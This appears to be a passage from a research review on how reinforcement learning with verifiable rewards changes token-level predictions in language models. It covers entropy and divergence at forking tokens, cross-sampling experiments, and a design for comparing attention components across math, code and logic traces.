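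DAPO and SimpleRL differ in several ways, including their training data, so comparing them cannot show what any one setting does. To isolate the effect of the upper clipping limit, *Sparse but Critical* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, setting the limit to 0.28 in one run and 0.2 in the other. The 0.2 run changed fewer positions but changed the most affected ones more. Its large changes were concentrated where the base model had been uncertain, and the trained model had lower entropy at those positions. The 0.28 run spread changes over more positions, including more where the base model had been confident.

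Not all fine-tuning produces sparse changes. The same researchers also applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token, to Qwen2.5-32B, using 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Far more positions changed than under DAPO, and divergence was elevated along the whole answer. The fine-tuned model also more often favoured tokens that the base model had ranked low. However, the two methods differed in both their objective and their training text. Supervised fine-tuning used text written by another model, whereas RLVR used text that the model had generated itself. Imitating another model's style could by itself change predictions almost everywhere.

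Where RLVR made a large change, it mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. During a DAPO run, the largest divergences grew fastest, and the set of changed positions resembled the final set only near the end. Positions chosen with a half-trained checkpoint may therefore be the wrong ones for the finished model.

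On average, change was also greater near the start of an answer. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, the solutions $4\times7+5-9$ and $4\times9-7-5$ both begin with "4 ×", while $5-9+4\times7$ begins with "5 −". A program can list every valid solution, so Zhou and Li could see which openings the model stopped using.

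The test used 1,530 valid solutions written by the program and measured how probable each token was at steps 25 and 275 of one training run. Up to the first arithmetic operation, the average token lost 4.50 units of log-probability, which makes it about 90 times less likely. After the first operation, the average loss was 0.28, or about a quarter of the token's probability. A second model, trained with GRPO, showed losses of 8.08 and 0.71. The log-probability loss up to the first operation was therefore about 16 times the loss after it in the first model and about 11 times in the second.

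Training mostly reduced how often the model started these solutions, rather than its ability to finish them. At step 275, the first model solved the puzzle through a chosen opening only 1.8% of the time on its own. When given a few words ending in that opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", it succeeded 21.2% of the time, up from 11.3% with the same help at step 50.

Zhou and Li found a similar concentration on six math benchmarks with larger Qwen2.5 models. In one word problem, a baker plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than planned, drops 5, and has 110 left. The base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After training with SimpleRL, the model never did so in 64 attempts, and in 53 of them it set up an equation with $x$.

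This evidence concerns lost variety, not the source of the accuracy gain. Because the researchers scored all valid solutions, including those the model no longer produced, a large drop at the opening partly reflects the model narrowing to one approach. The evidence still matters for choosing sites, because many of the most changed positions will be choices of method at the start of an answer, which may have little in common with a "wait" two thousand tokens later. If the math sites come mostly from openings and the code sites from the middle of traces, any difference between them could be due to position.

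### Confident predictions can change too

High entropy and large change are easy to confuse because they often occur together. But DAPO, as described earlier, changed confident predictions as well as uncertain ones. Conversely, some high-entropy positions hardly changed. All four combinations are possible:

| Example | Base model | RL-trained model | Base entropy | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
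| Uncertain, changed | "So" 50%, "But" 30%, "Wait" 20% | "So" 10%, "But" 85%, "Wait" 5% | 1.03 | 0.165 |
| Uncertain, unchanged | "so" 50%, "thus" 50% | the same | 0.69 | 0 |
| Confident, changed | wrong loop 99%, right loop 1% | wrong loop 30%, right loop 70% | 0.056 | 0.32 |
| Confident, unchanged | word ending 99.9% | the same | 0.008 | 0 |

An entropy threshold of 0.672 selects the first two rows, and a divergence threshold of 0.1 selects the first and third. Using entropy alone would miss the loop, which has the largest change in the table.

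This finding is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because the two rest on different measures. Wang and colleagues, who also used DAPO, reported that training mainly altered the entropy of high-entropy tokens. They grouped positions into bands by base-model entropy and averaged the change in entropy within each band. A few large changes among thousands of stable tokens barely affect such an average. Entropy can also stay the same while the prediction reverses. If the loop went from 99/1 to 1/99, its entropy would be 0.056 before and after, but the JS divergence would be 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69.

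Training can reverse a confident prediction, even though each update has little effect on confident tokens, because the rare alternative gets a large push. If each batch raised the right loop's probability by the full 28% that DAPO allows, it would take about 18 batches to go from 1% to 70%, and about 24 with a limit of 20%. It would take longer in practice because the model won't sample the rare token in many batches. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* tested how much these rare samples matter by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B without letting it draw its least likely tokens. Even a mild filter, which kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, made the trained model substantially worse. The filter removes the 1% loop, but it also removes unusual words at uncertain positions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from each.

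Most of the change in token probabilities in any single update may still occur at uncertain positions. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined GRPO training after the early period of rapid improvement. More than 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update, and the larger changes were mainly at high-entropy tokens. Among the most-changed tokens, numbers and mathematical symbols ranked slightly ahead of words like "wait", and connecting words such as "therefore" ranked last. These differences were small, but they give no reason to assume that training concentrates on words associated with reconsidering.

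### Exchanging tokens between the two models

A changed probability matters for accuracy only if the model's answers would be worse without it. *Sparse but Critical* tested this by cross-sampling, in which two models write one answer together. One model is the main writer. Before each token, both models compute their next-token distributions for the text so far, and the rule for drawing the token is

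$$o_t\sim\begin{cases}\text{the other model} & \text{if } \mathrm{JS}_t>\varepsilon,\\ \text{the main writer} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the forward direction, the base model generates most of the text. At the "So/But/Wait" site, the divergence of 0.165 exceeds a threshold of, say, 0.03, so the trained model supplies the next word, which is "But" 85% of the time instead of 30%. The base model then continues from that word. In the reverse direction, the trained model generates most of the text and the base model supplies the words at the divergent sites. To see how accuracy changed with the number of interventions, the researchers also stopped intervening after a set number, such as 10 or 50, and let the main model finish alone.

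The results for Qwen2.5-32B count only the interventions that produced a different token. Accuracy is the average over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Problems | Recipe | Direction | Tokens changed per answer | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
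| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.5% | about 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

Some recovery is guaranteed by the design. With a threshold of zero, the trained model would make the choice wherever the two models differed at all, and the result would be the trained model itself. What is informative is how few tokens it took. The researchers prove a bound for a version of the rule that uses KL divergence, a one-directional relative of JS divergence. If the rule leaves $N_0$ tokens to the main writer, then

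$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{mixed answers}\,\|\,\text{other model's answers})\le\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0].$$

With a threshold of 0.03 and 900 such tokens, the right-hand side of the bound is 27, which is far too large to guarantee similar accuracy. The small number of exchanges needed is therefore a property of these models and doesn't follow from the theorem.

The researchers set a different threshold for each pair of models and each direction, from 0.03 to 0.1 for the runs above and as low as 0.002 for Mistral, so "divergent" has no fixed meaning across the table's rows. The interventions also happen in order, so a budget of 20 tests only the first 20 divergent sites in an answer and doesn't show what later ones would do alone. Accuracy rose and fell fairly smoothly as the budget grew, which suggests that the gain comes from many decisions rather than one or two.

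Cross-sampling picks sites by divergence, so it doesn't directly show whether accuracy depends on high-entropy sites. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compared several ways of choosing which tokens to replace, using three pairs of models on AIME 2024. The base model sampled each token, and the trained model resampled it if the site met the criterion being tested. The criteria were high base-model entropy, high KL divergence, and a strongly negative signed log-probability difference for the sampled token. All three recovered the trained model's accuracy by replacing between 5% and 30% of tokens. Signed difference required the fewest replacements, around 10%, followed by divergence and then entropy. Replacing tokens at random improved accuracy much more slowly.

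Signed difference does better partly because it uses more information. Entropy and divergence describe only the position, whereas signed difference also depends on which token the base model drew. At the example site, a cutoff of −0.5 keeps "But" and redraws "So" and "Wait" from the trained model, so it intervenes 70% of the time instead of every time. "But" then has a probability of $0.3+0.7\times0.85=0.895$, slightly above the trained model's 0.85.

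Pushing further in the same direction can help. The researchers took a DAPO model and exaggerated its differences from the base model by a tenth at selected positions:

$$\log\pi_{\text{new}}(v)=\log q_{t,v}+0.1\,\Delta_t(v)+\text{constant}.$$

Doing this at 5.2% of positions raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.3%, and doing it at 20% gave no further improvement. This is good evidence that the direction of change at a small share of positions affects accuracy, since the intervention improves on the trained model.

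Entropy came last in this comparison because the two models agree at many uncertain positions, so replacing tokens there has no effect. Entropy is therefore a less precise way to find the important sites, but high-entropy sites still matter. In the experiment by Akgül and colleagues described earlier, replacing tokens at such sites alone recovered much or all of the accuracy gain.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect of single tokens within one model. They replaced a token with its most likely alternative, sampled several continuations from both versions, and compared how often each version led to a correct answer. Replacing high-entropy tokens changed accuracy considerably in the first fifth of an answer but had little effect in the last fifth. Yet training worked better with extra weight on later tokens than on earlier ones. The tokens that most influenced an answer were not the most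 useful to train on, which is another reason to separate claims about driving from claims about dependence.

All the exchanges between base and trained models used competition math. Before a study compares components in code or logic, it should repeat the exchange there, with randomly chosen sites as a control. In code, it should also keep separate counts of programs that fail to run and programs that give wrong results, because a swapped variable name can break a program without changing the reasoning behind it.

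### Sample both kinds of site

The study comparing math, code and logic should sample both high-entropy and high-divergence sites and report the results for each separately. The high-entropy sites, chosen with the base model, show how often training changes anything at a fork and which components act there, whether or not training changes anything. The high-divergence sites show what changed inside the network where training had a clear effect, including places where the base model was confident. Sites that meet both criteria belong in both sets, and the study should report how many there are.

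Pooling the two sets would make the domains hard to compare because the proportion of high-entropy sites may vary by domain. Suppose 80% of the pooled math sites are high-entropy but only 40% of the code sites are, because much of a program is predictable syntax. The active components could then differ between math and code because of this imbalance, even if both domains used the same components at each kind of site.

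The way the threshold is set can create a similar imbalance. Liu and colleagues found that a cutoff computed over a whole batch could mark as few as 4.34% of the tokens in a low-entropy answer. A cutoff computed within each answer marks the same share of tokens in every answer, but it does so by lowering the entropy required in confident answers. The study should therefore record each marked token's entropy as well as its rank. It should also record the token's position in the answer and the clipping limit used in training, since both affect where the changes occur.

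## Matching forking tokens across math, code and logic traces

After sampling sites from math, code and logic traces, a researcher must match each math site with a counterpart in the other two domains. It is better to pair sites by their role in the reasoning, such as questioning a result or starting a new case, than by identical words such as "but" or "wait". Pairing by word works badly because the words at uncertain sites vary with the domain, the model and its training, and because the same word can play different roles.

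### Which tokens fork in each domain

Most of the evidence comes from math, where connecting words have high entropy in several models. He et al. found "since", "therefore" and "thus" among the high-entropy tokens of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, similar to what Wang et al. had found in Qwen3-8B. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang et al. (2025) studied a 7B Qwen2.5 base model's answers to competition problems. Words that mark cause, contrast or sequence had higher average entropy than the remaining tokens. Entropy was also higher in sentences containing words like "verify" or "check", and in sentences unlike anything the base model had written before reinforcement learning, than in other sentences.

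Other studies find mathematical symbols at high-entropy positions instead. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly "sqrt", "times" and line breaks, while "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" appeared among the 1% with the lowest probability. The two groups can differ because a model sometimes samples an improbable token where entropy is low. If "So" has a probability of 98% and "Wait" 2%, the entropy is only 0.10 nats, but the model will still sometimes write "Wait". Selecting tokens by entropy alone misses these cases.

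Li and colleagues found both words and symbols among high-entropy tokens. Words such as "Maybe", "Wait" and "First" tended to appear where attention was concentrated on a few earlier positions, while symbol fragments such as "frac" and "theta" tended to appear where it was widely spread. Pooling the two would mix tokens where attention heads behave quite differently.

The most common forks that Al-Khalili and colleagues found on AIME were variables, digits and operators, such as "a", "5" and "=". On AIME 2024, 83% of their forks came during or right after a key step, often in the middle of an equation. But the model may not have been uncertain at these positions. The paper's printed entropy formula lacks a minus sign, so code that follows it would branch where the model is most confident, which is where one would expect to find digits and operators. One of the paper's comparisons is consistent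 with the code having this error. Branching at the formula's highest value used 21.1 million tokens, the same as branching by entropy, while branching at its lowest value used 20.14 million. The list of symbols is therefore weak evidence about high-entropy forks.

A model's training also affects which tokens are forks. Pang and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B to match numbers in company reports. After RLVR alone, the tokens that passed their sampling test were mostly generic, such as "but", "if", "because" and "possible". When the model first learned from 10,000 explanations written by people, the forks after RLVR were mostly words from the task, such as "different", "annual" and "firm". This task is not math, code or a logic puzzle, but training differences could also skew comparisons between those domains. For example, if a math model had only RLVR and a code model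 first imitated worked solutions, their forks could differ for reasons unrelated to the domain.

For code, the closest match to the math evidence is in an appendix by Cheng and colleagues. They repeated their analysis on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The same groups of words and sentences had higher entropy, which suggests that models are uncertain at connecting words and checks in both domains. But they used different models for math and code, so the sizes of the two effects are not comparable. The analysis also averages entropy over chosen groups, so it can't show which tokens in code have the highest entropy.

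Two studies measured token entropy in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. *EARL* examined more than 210,000 tokens written by a 7B coding model. Entropy was high at words that control what a circuit does and when, such as "if", "always" and "posedge", and near zero in headers, port lists and "endmodule". *DecoRTL* (2025) also found peaks at "if" and "always", but it found a peak at "endmodule" too, and fairly high entropy in headers and port declarations. *EARL* used a model already fine-tuned on Verilog, which may have made those parts routine. Earlier research reviewed in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) located the difficulty at the start of each new line, because the first token largely determines what the line will do. All these results concern the code itself rather than the reasoning a model writes before it.

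Entropy also has a different scale in code. In *EARL*, more than 80% of tokens had an entropy below 0.15, whereas the top 20% in Wang and colleagues' math traces began at 0.672. A top-20% rule would therefore count a Verilog token as a fork even if the model gave 96% of the probability to one choice. *SPINE* (2025) also objects to fixed percentages, because the scale can shift from one prompt to the next. An absolute threshold avoids this problem but selects fewer forking tokens in code. In *AdaDec* (2025), about 13% of code-generation steps had an entropy above 1.2 in the smallest Qwen3 model, and fewer than 10% did in the other models.

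No published work appears to measure which tokens fork in logic puzzles. The nearest evidence comes from Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), who wrote more than 3,000 algorithm problems for *AlgBench* and examined entropy near "wait", "but" and "maybe". In many failed answers, the model set up a correct solution and then dropped it with a remark such as "Wait, maybe there is a better solution." *AlgBench* attributes this to nearby low-entropy tokens, such as constants and brackets. However, these tokens are common throughout this kind of solution, so finding them near a change of plan doesn't show that they caused it. The problems are also closer to programming than to Sudoku. Including logic in the comparison will require measuring entropy on logic traces first.

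### Why matching by word fails

The word "but" has at least three uses. In "But 3 times 4 is 12, not 7", it introduces a correction. In "One root is positive but the other is negative", it marks a contrast, and the reasoning continues as before. In "But if $x$ is negative, the inequality flips", it opens a new case. Suppose one attention head carries information about mistakes forward in both math and code. If "but" mostly introduces corrections in the math traces and marks contrasts in the code traces, the head will seem to matter only in math.

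"Wait" is less ambiguous but still has more than one use. In the trace that DeepSeek-AI published, an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used it to question a result after squaring an equation twice. In the example from Sun and colleagues, the model used it to abandon a method that was working.

Pairing very common words, such as "the" in a math trace with "the" in a code trace, would also produce many matches that have little to do with reasoning. In *Sparse but Critical*, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at positions that training changed a lot, but training changed very little at most of its occurrences. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) notes that "the" and "it" can have high entropy simply because the sentence structure is still undecided.

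Matching by word also misses valid pairs, because "Hmm", "Actually" and "Let me check that again" can all introduce the same kind of doubt. If a model tends to write "Wait" in math and "Actually" in code, matching by word would discard many of the best pairs.

Program text and reasoning text should be in separate sets, because the same word can have a different function in each. When a model writes the line `if n == 0:`, it is writing an instruction for the program to carry out later, but when it writes "If A is lying, then B is telling the truth", it is working through a case itself. Both uses of "if" have a similar logical form and may have high entropy, but only the second is a step in the model's reasoning.

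### Matching by function

A function here is what the model does at a site. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* sorted planning phrases in math into deduction, branching and backtracking. Five narrower classes are more useful for comparing domains, because each has recognisable examples in all three:

| Function | Math | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubting a result | "But $x=5$ doesn't work" | "Actually, this loop skips the last item" | "Wait, row 4 already has a 7" |
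| Splitting into cases | "If $x$ is negative" | "When the list is empty" | "Suppose A is lying" |
| Making an assumption | "Let $a$ be the smaller number" | "Assume the input is sorted" | "Assume everyone always lies or never does" |
| Choosing a method | "Try substitution" | "A lookup table would be faster" | "Start with the fullest row" |
| Declaring an answer | "So $x=13$" | "The fix is to return an empty list" | "Therefore B is the liar" |

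Some labels need a rule to separate them. For example, "suppose" starts a case if there is an alternative to consider, and introduces an assumption otherwise. A sixth label, "none", covers everything else, including a choice between "so" and "thus". It will probably be the largest class, since most high-entropy tokens aren't involved in planning.

The traces should all come from one model, on problems it solves about equally often in each domain. Otherwise, a difference between math and code might only reflect difficulty. The comparison should exclude text the model didn't write, such as error messages.

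After labelling, the researcher groups the sites by function and then by entropy. In *HE-SNR*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for where to put the entropy boundaries. They studied 500 successful attempts by AI agents to fix real software, and computed entropy over the ten most likely tokens, only for the agents' actions, such as commands and code changes. Where the model's first choice differed from the recorded token, the distribution of entropy peaked near 0.69 and 1.10, the values for an even choice between two tokens and among three, respectively. The same peaks appeared for 5,000 math questions in all four base models tested.

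Boundaries should fall between these peaks so that similar choices are in the same band. Bands of 0.5 to 0.9, 0.9 to 1.25, and above 1.25 roughly separate two-way, three-way and wider choices. The lower limit of 0.5 corresponds to an 80/20 choice. A limit of 0.672 would split the first peak, keeping a 60/40 choice but dropping a 65/35 one.

The next variable to match is relative position, the token's place in the trace divided by the trace's length. Matching to the same third of the trace is usually practical. Position matters because RLVR's changes are larger on average near the start of an answer. Li and colleagues report that attention also tends to be more widely spread there, and in *DecoRTL* entropy fell as the code went on.

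The last criterion is trace length, because tokens at the same relative position can have very different amounts of earlier context. Halfway through a 1,000-token trace, an attention head can read from about 500 earlier trace tokens, compared with 10,000 halfway through a 20,000-token trace. Keeping matched traces within a factor of two in length limits this difference.

Five functions, three entropy bands, three positions and three length ranges make 135 combinations. With 2,000 labelled sites in each domain, that leaves an average of about 15 sites per combination, and many combinations will be empty. If researchers have to relax a criterion, they should widen the length ranges first and keep the function fixed. They should also report how many sites had no match, because these may be the most typical of their domain. Leaving them out could make math, code and logic look more alike than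 they are.

### Control sites

Even well-matched sites can share components for reasons unrelated to forking. For example, a head might be active at every math and code fork because it is active everywhere. Three sets of control sites, taken from the same traces where possible, help rule this out.

Low-entropy sites show which components are always active. They should come from the same third of the trace as the fork and have an entropy below, say, 0.01. Where possible, they should also be at a similar position in the sentence. Many forks come at the start of a sentence, so comparing them with word endings would mostly pick out components that respond to sentence boundaries.

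The second set has the same words at places where they are not forks, such as the nearly forced "but" in "not only the sum but also the product", or "wait" in the phrase "wait time" in a problem about queues. If a head is just as active at these sites, it probably helps to produce the word itself. This control is quite strict because the model gives the word a high probability there, so any component that simply promotes the word should be strongly active.

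The third set consists of high-entropy sites labeled "none", where the model is uncertain but isn't doubting a result or choosing a method. Without them, a component that responds to uncertainty in general could look like one that responds to mistakes.

A component is a good candidate for "doubting a result" if it has more effect at those sites than at any of the three kinds of control. This has to be true within each domain before any comparison between domains. Otherwise, an attention head that has a large effect throughout code could look like a shared part of the mechanism for doubt.

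### A worked example

Three short invented traces show how the matching works. The matched site is in bold, and other uses of "but" are in italics. In the math trace, a model solves an equation:

> I need to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 1. Expanding gives 3x − 4 = 2x + 1, so x = 5. **But** at x = 5 the left side is 3 and the right side is 11. The 3 has to multiply the 4 as well, so 3x − 12 = 2x + 1 and x = 13.

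In the code trace, a function should return the last $n$ items of a list, and one of its unit tests fails:

> The slice `items[-n:]` takes the last n items, so the function looks right. The test with n = 2 passes *but* the test with n = 0 fails. **Actually**, −0 is the same as 0, so the slice returns the whole list. I'll return an empty list when n is 0.

In the logic trace, each of two people either always lies or always tells the truth:

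> A says that B is a liar, and B says that they are the same kind. Suppose A is lying. Then B is telling the truth, so that settles it. **Wait**, B's claim would then be false, because they would be different kinds. *But* if A is telling the truth, B is a liar and B's claim is false, which fits. So A is the truth-teller and B is the liar.

Suppose the model gave these probabilities at the five sites:

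| Site | Function | Most likely tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, "But" | Doubting a result | "So" 50%, "But" 30%, "Wait" 20% | 1.03 |
| Code, "Actually" | Doubting a result | "So" 45%, "Actually" 35%, "The" 20% | 1.05 |
| Logic, "Wait" | Doubting a result | "So" 55%, "Wait" 25%, "Then" 20% | 1.00 |
| Logic, "But" | Splitting into cases | "If" 50%, "But" 30%, "Now" 20% | 1.03 |
| Code, "but" | None (contrast) | "but" 70%, "and" 30% | 0.61 |

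The tokens "But", "Actually" and "Wait" form a match. At each, the model retracts something it has just accepted. All three are in the middle entropy band and occur in the middle third of their traces.

The "But" in the logic trace does not match the math site, because the model has already rejected the first case by then and is moving on to the second. Both sites have the same word, the same entropy and the same 30% probability, and both are in the middle third of their traces, so only the function label rules out a match. The "but" in the code trace is easier to exclude because it only contrasts two test results and is in a lower entropy band.

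Even the correct match is imperfect, because the doubt in the code trace follows a reported test failure, whereas in the other two traces the model detects its own mistake. Processing a failure report may involve different attention heads from detecting that 3 doesn't equal 11. A larger study should record whether outside evidence prompted each doubt and match on that too, or at least check whether it changes the result.

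### Labelling the sites

A study with thousands of sites will probably need a language model to do most of the labelling and people to check a sample. The model should label each occurrence in context. The word list in *ARES* gave each word the same label wherever it appeared, which would treat every "but" alike.

Phrases are a better starting point. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Randomly removing 30% of the phrases on this list didn't change the overall pattern of its results. The method could suggest candidate sites in code and logic too, but each domain would need its own list, since one built from math would miss phrases such as "this test expects".

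For longer stretches of reasoning, Sun and colleagues split incorrect answers at blank lines, had one model combine the pieces into sections with summaries, and had another label the errors in each section. A similar first pass could mark where a model changes method, and a second pass could then find the exact token.

The labeller should see the problem, the trace up to the site, and the next sentence or two, since the function often becomes clear only from what follows. It shouldn't see the entropy or any measurements of components. A useful test is to relabel a sample with the word at the site (e.g. "wait") blanked out. If many labels change, the labeller has been relying on the word, and the study is matching sites by word rather than by function.

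To check the labels, two people should independently label the same random sample from each domain, without seeing the model's answers. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who nearly always choose "none" will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people agree on 80% of sites, and each uses "none" for 60% and the other five labels for 8% each. Chance agreement is $0.6^2+5\times0.08^2=0.392$, so kappa is $(0.8-0.392)/(1-0.392)$, or about 0.67. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The same calculation can then compare the model's labels with those the two people settle on after discussing their disagreements.

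The researcher should calculate kappa separately for math, code and logic, because a single figure could hide unreliable labels in one domain. If labels are reliable in math but not in code, many code sites marked "doubting a result" will be something else. The components found there will look less like those in math, even if the model processes real cases of doubt the same way in both domains. The researcher should also check which labels people confuse. If they often confuse cases with assumptions in logic puzzles, the researcher should rewrite the definitions or merge the two classes in every domain before measuring any components.

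## Choosing which trained models to compare

Suppose a model trained on math, code and logic together has an attention head that promotes "But", "Actually" and "Wait" at doubting sites in all three domains. Comparing this model with the base model would show whether the head's effect grew during training. It wouldn't show whether training on math alone would have increased the effect at the code sites, or whether each domain's problems strengthened it separately.

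Separate training runs can distinguish these cases. Let $E_k(M,e)$ be the effect of component $k$ in model $M$ at sites from domain $e$, such as how far the log-probability of the doubting word falls when the researcher switches the component off. If $M_0$ is the base model and $M_d$ the model trained on domain $d$, the strengthening is

$$S_k(d,e)=E_k(M_d,e)-E_k(M_0,e).$$

Here are some invented effects for one head:

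| Model | Math sites | Code sites | Logic sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Trained on math | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Trained on code | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Trained on logic | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Trained on all three | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The first row shows that the three domains already shared this head before training. The middle rows show that math and code training barely changed its effect at logic sites, while logic training increased it in all three domains. Without these rows, the last row would suggest that any RLVR strengthens the head everywhere.

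### The set of runs

A full design trains one base model in five ways: with reinforcement learning on math, on code, on logic and on a mixture of the three, and without it on worked solutions. Using two random seeds for each gives ten trained models. This is feasible for small models. Each run in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) took 20 to 27 GPU-hours on a model with 4 billion parameters, so ten similar runs would take 200 to 270. But those runs limited answers to 3,072 tokens, and longer answers would take more GPU-hours.

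The alternative that takes the least compute is to compare models that other developers have already released, but these were trained from different starting models. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 released models with their starting versions. Models trained only on code gained an average of 15.44 points on math, more than they gained on code. Much of the math gain came from one model whose score on GSM8K rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. A starting score that low in a recent 7B model probably reflects trouble answering in the expected way as well as weak math.

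The effect of training can also depend on whether the starting model was already instruction-tuned. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same programming problems. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 56.4% to 50.8% for the base version but rose from 69.0% to 72.0% for the instruction-tuned version. Starting from an instruction-tuned model reduces problems with answer format, but the earlier training may already have strengthened the components under study.

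All the runs should use the same algorithm, settings and number of steps, because differences in training can look like differences between domains. Li, Pan and colleagues made 12 passes over their math problems with 8 answers per question, but 25 passes over their puzzles with 5 answers per question. In a math run by Hu and colleagues, the gap between the gain on math and the change on other tasks grew from 2.1 points at step 100 to 6.2 at step 1,200. A long puzzle run could therefore look more specialised than a short math run only because it was longer.

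Training for the same number of steps in each domain doesn't guarantee equal learning, since a group of answers that are all right or all wrong provides no training signal. The problems in each domain should therefore be about equally hard for the base model. Difficulty also affects transfer. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that filtering problems by difficulty improved accuracy within a domain but harmed transfer to others. Saving checkpoints would let a researcher compare the runs at the same step and also at the same improvement in the domain each was trained on.

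Each domain also needs several kinds of problem. When Li, Pan and colleagues trained the base version on one set of logic puzzles, its accuracy on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each person always lies or always tells the truth, fell from 17.9% to 16.6%. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised it to 94.3%. Training on general math problems left accuracy on Countdown near zero, while training on Countdown raised it to 76.6%. A run on a single kind of puzzle would reveal the components for that puzzle, which might differ from those for logic in general.

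The mixed run tests whether the domains come to rely on the same components when one model learns all of them. It can keep either the total number of problems or the number per domain fixed. Hu and colleagues kept the total fixed, using about 13,300 problems from each of three domains instead of 40,000 from one. Cheng, Hao and colleagues kept the number per domain fixed, combining 3,000 problems from each of six domains into a set of 18,000. A fixed total allows the same number of steps as the other runs, but each domain gets only a third of the training. If compute is short, the mixed run is the first to drop, because the three separate runs already show what each domain's training strengthens.

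The supervised run helps separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of studying math. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on math problems with reinforcement learning and another to imitate a larger model's long solutions to the same problems. Reinforcement learning raised the average on four math benchmarks from 27.7% to 53.8%, and imitation raised it to 49.8%. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 29.7% to 40.6% with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.9% with imitation. A component that grew stronger only with reinforcement learning would therefore be a better candidate for explaining the gain on code than one that grew stronger in both models.

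As in *Sparse but Critical*, the supervised model learned from another model's text, so training on the base model's own correct answers would be a cleaner control. The supervised and reinforcement learning models should also be compared at the same sites. In one word problem, 15 tokens changed rank after reinforcement learning and 390 after supervised training, so selecting sites by rank change would give the two models very different sets.

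A second seed shows how much two runs differ by chance. Suppose two math runs that differ only in their seed share 60% of their most strengthened heads. An overlap of 55% between a math run and a code run is then almost as high as one could expect. If the two math runs shared 90%, the same 55% would suggest a real difference between domains. With only one seed, researchers cannot tell these cases apart. *REASONING GYM* (2025) used three independent runs for each of its cross-domain tests.

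The models also need to be tested the same way. Hu and colleagues list two math runs that had the same starting model, algorithm and amount of training but scored 87.1% and 72.6% on MATH-500. Their other math runs from that model all scored 72% to 73%, so the gap more likely comes from a change in how they ran the test than from chance.

### How accuracy transfers between domains

The clearest asymmetry is between math and logic. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on each of four domains, with 5,000 problems per domain and identical GRPO settings. The logic problems were all knights-and-knaves puzzles, and the puzzle domain covered 36 other kinds. The table gives accuracy at the first and last training steps.

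| Trained on | MATH500 | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 40.6% → 66.3% | 21.29% → 30.30% | 2.05% → 5.85% |
| Science | 41.8% → 62.6% | 22.29% → 25.92% | 1.54% → 3.85% |
| Logic | 36.4% → 60.6% | 21.14% → 97.70% | 2.82% → 6.21% |
| Puzzles | 40.2% → 58.4% | 20.14% → 32.90% | 2.31% → 29.04% |

Math scores rose by 18 to 26 points whatever the model trained on. Logic scores rose by 77 points after training on logic and by 4 to 13 points after other training. The logic-trained model's 97.70% comes from the training logs. It scored 88.14% in a separate final test, still far above the other three models.

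The study had no code domain, but Cheng, Hao and colleagues included math, code and logic among their six domains. In both the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, they found that math, code and science improved with training on other domains, while logic needed training on logic. They suggest this is because the base models had seen much more math, code and science than logic during pretraining. Yang and colleagues propose a similar explanation but did not test it.

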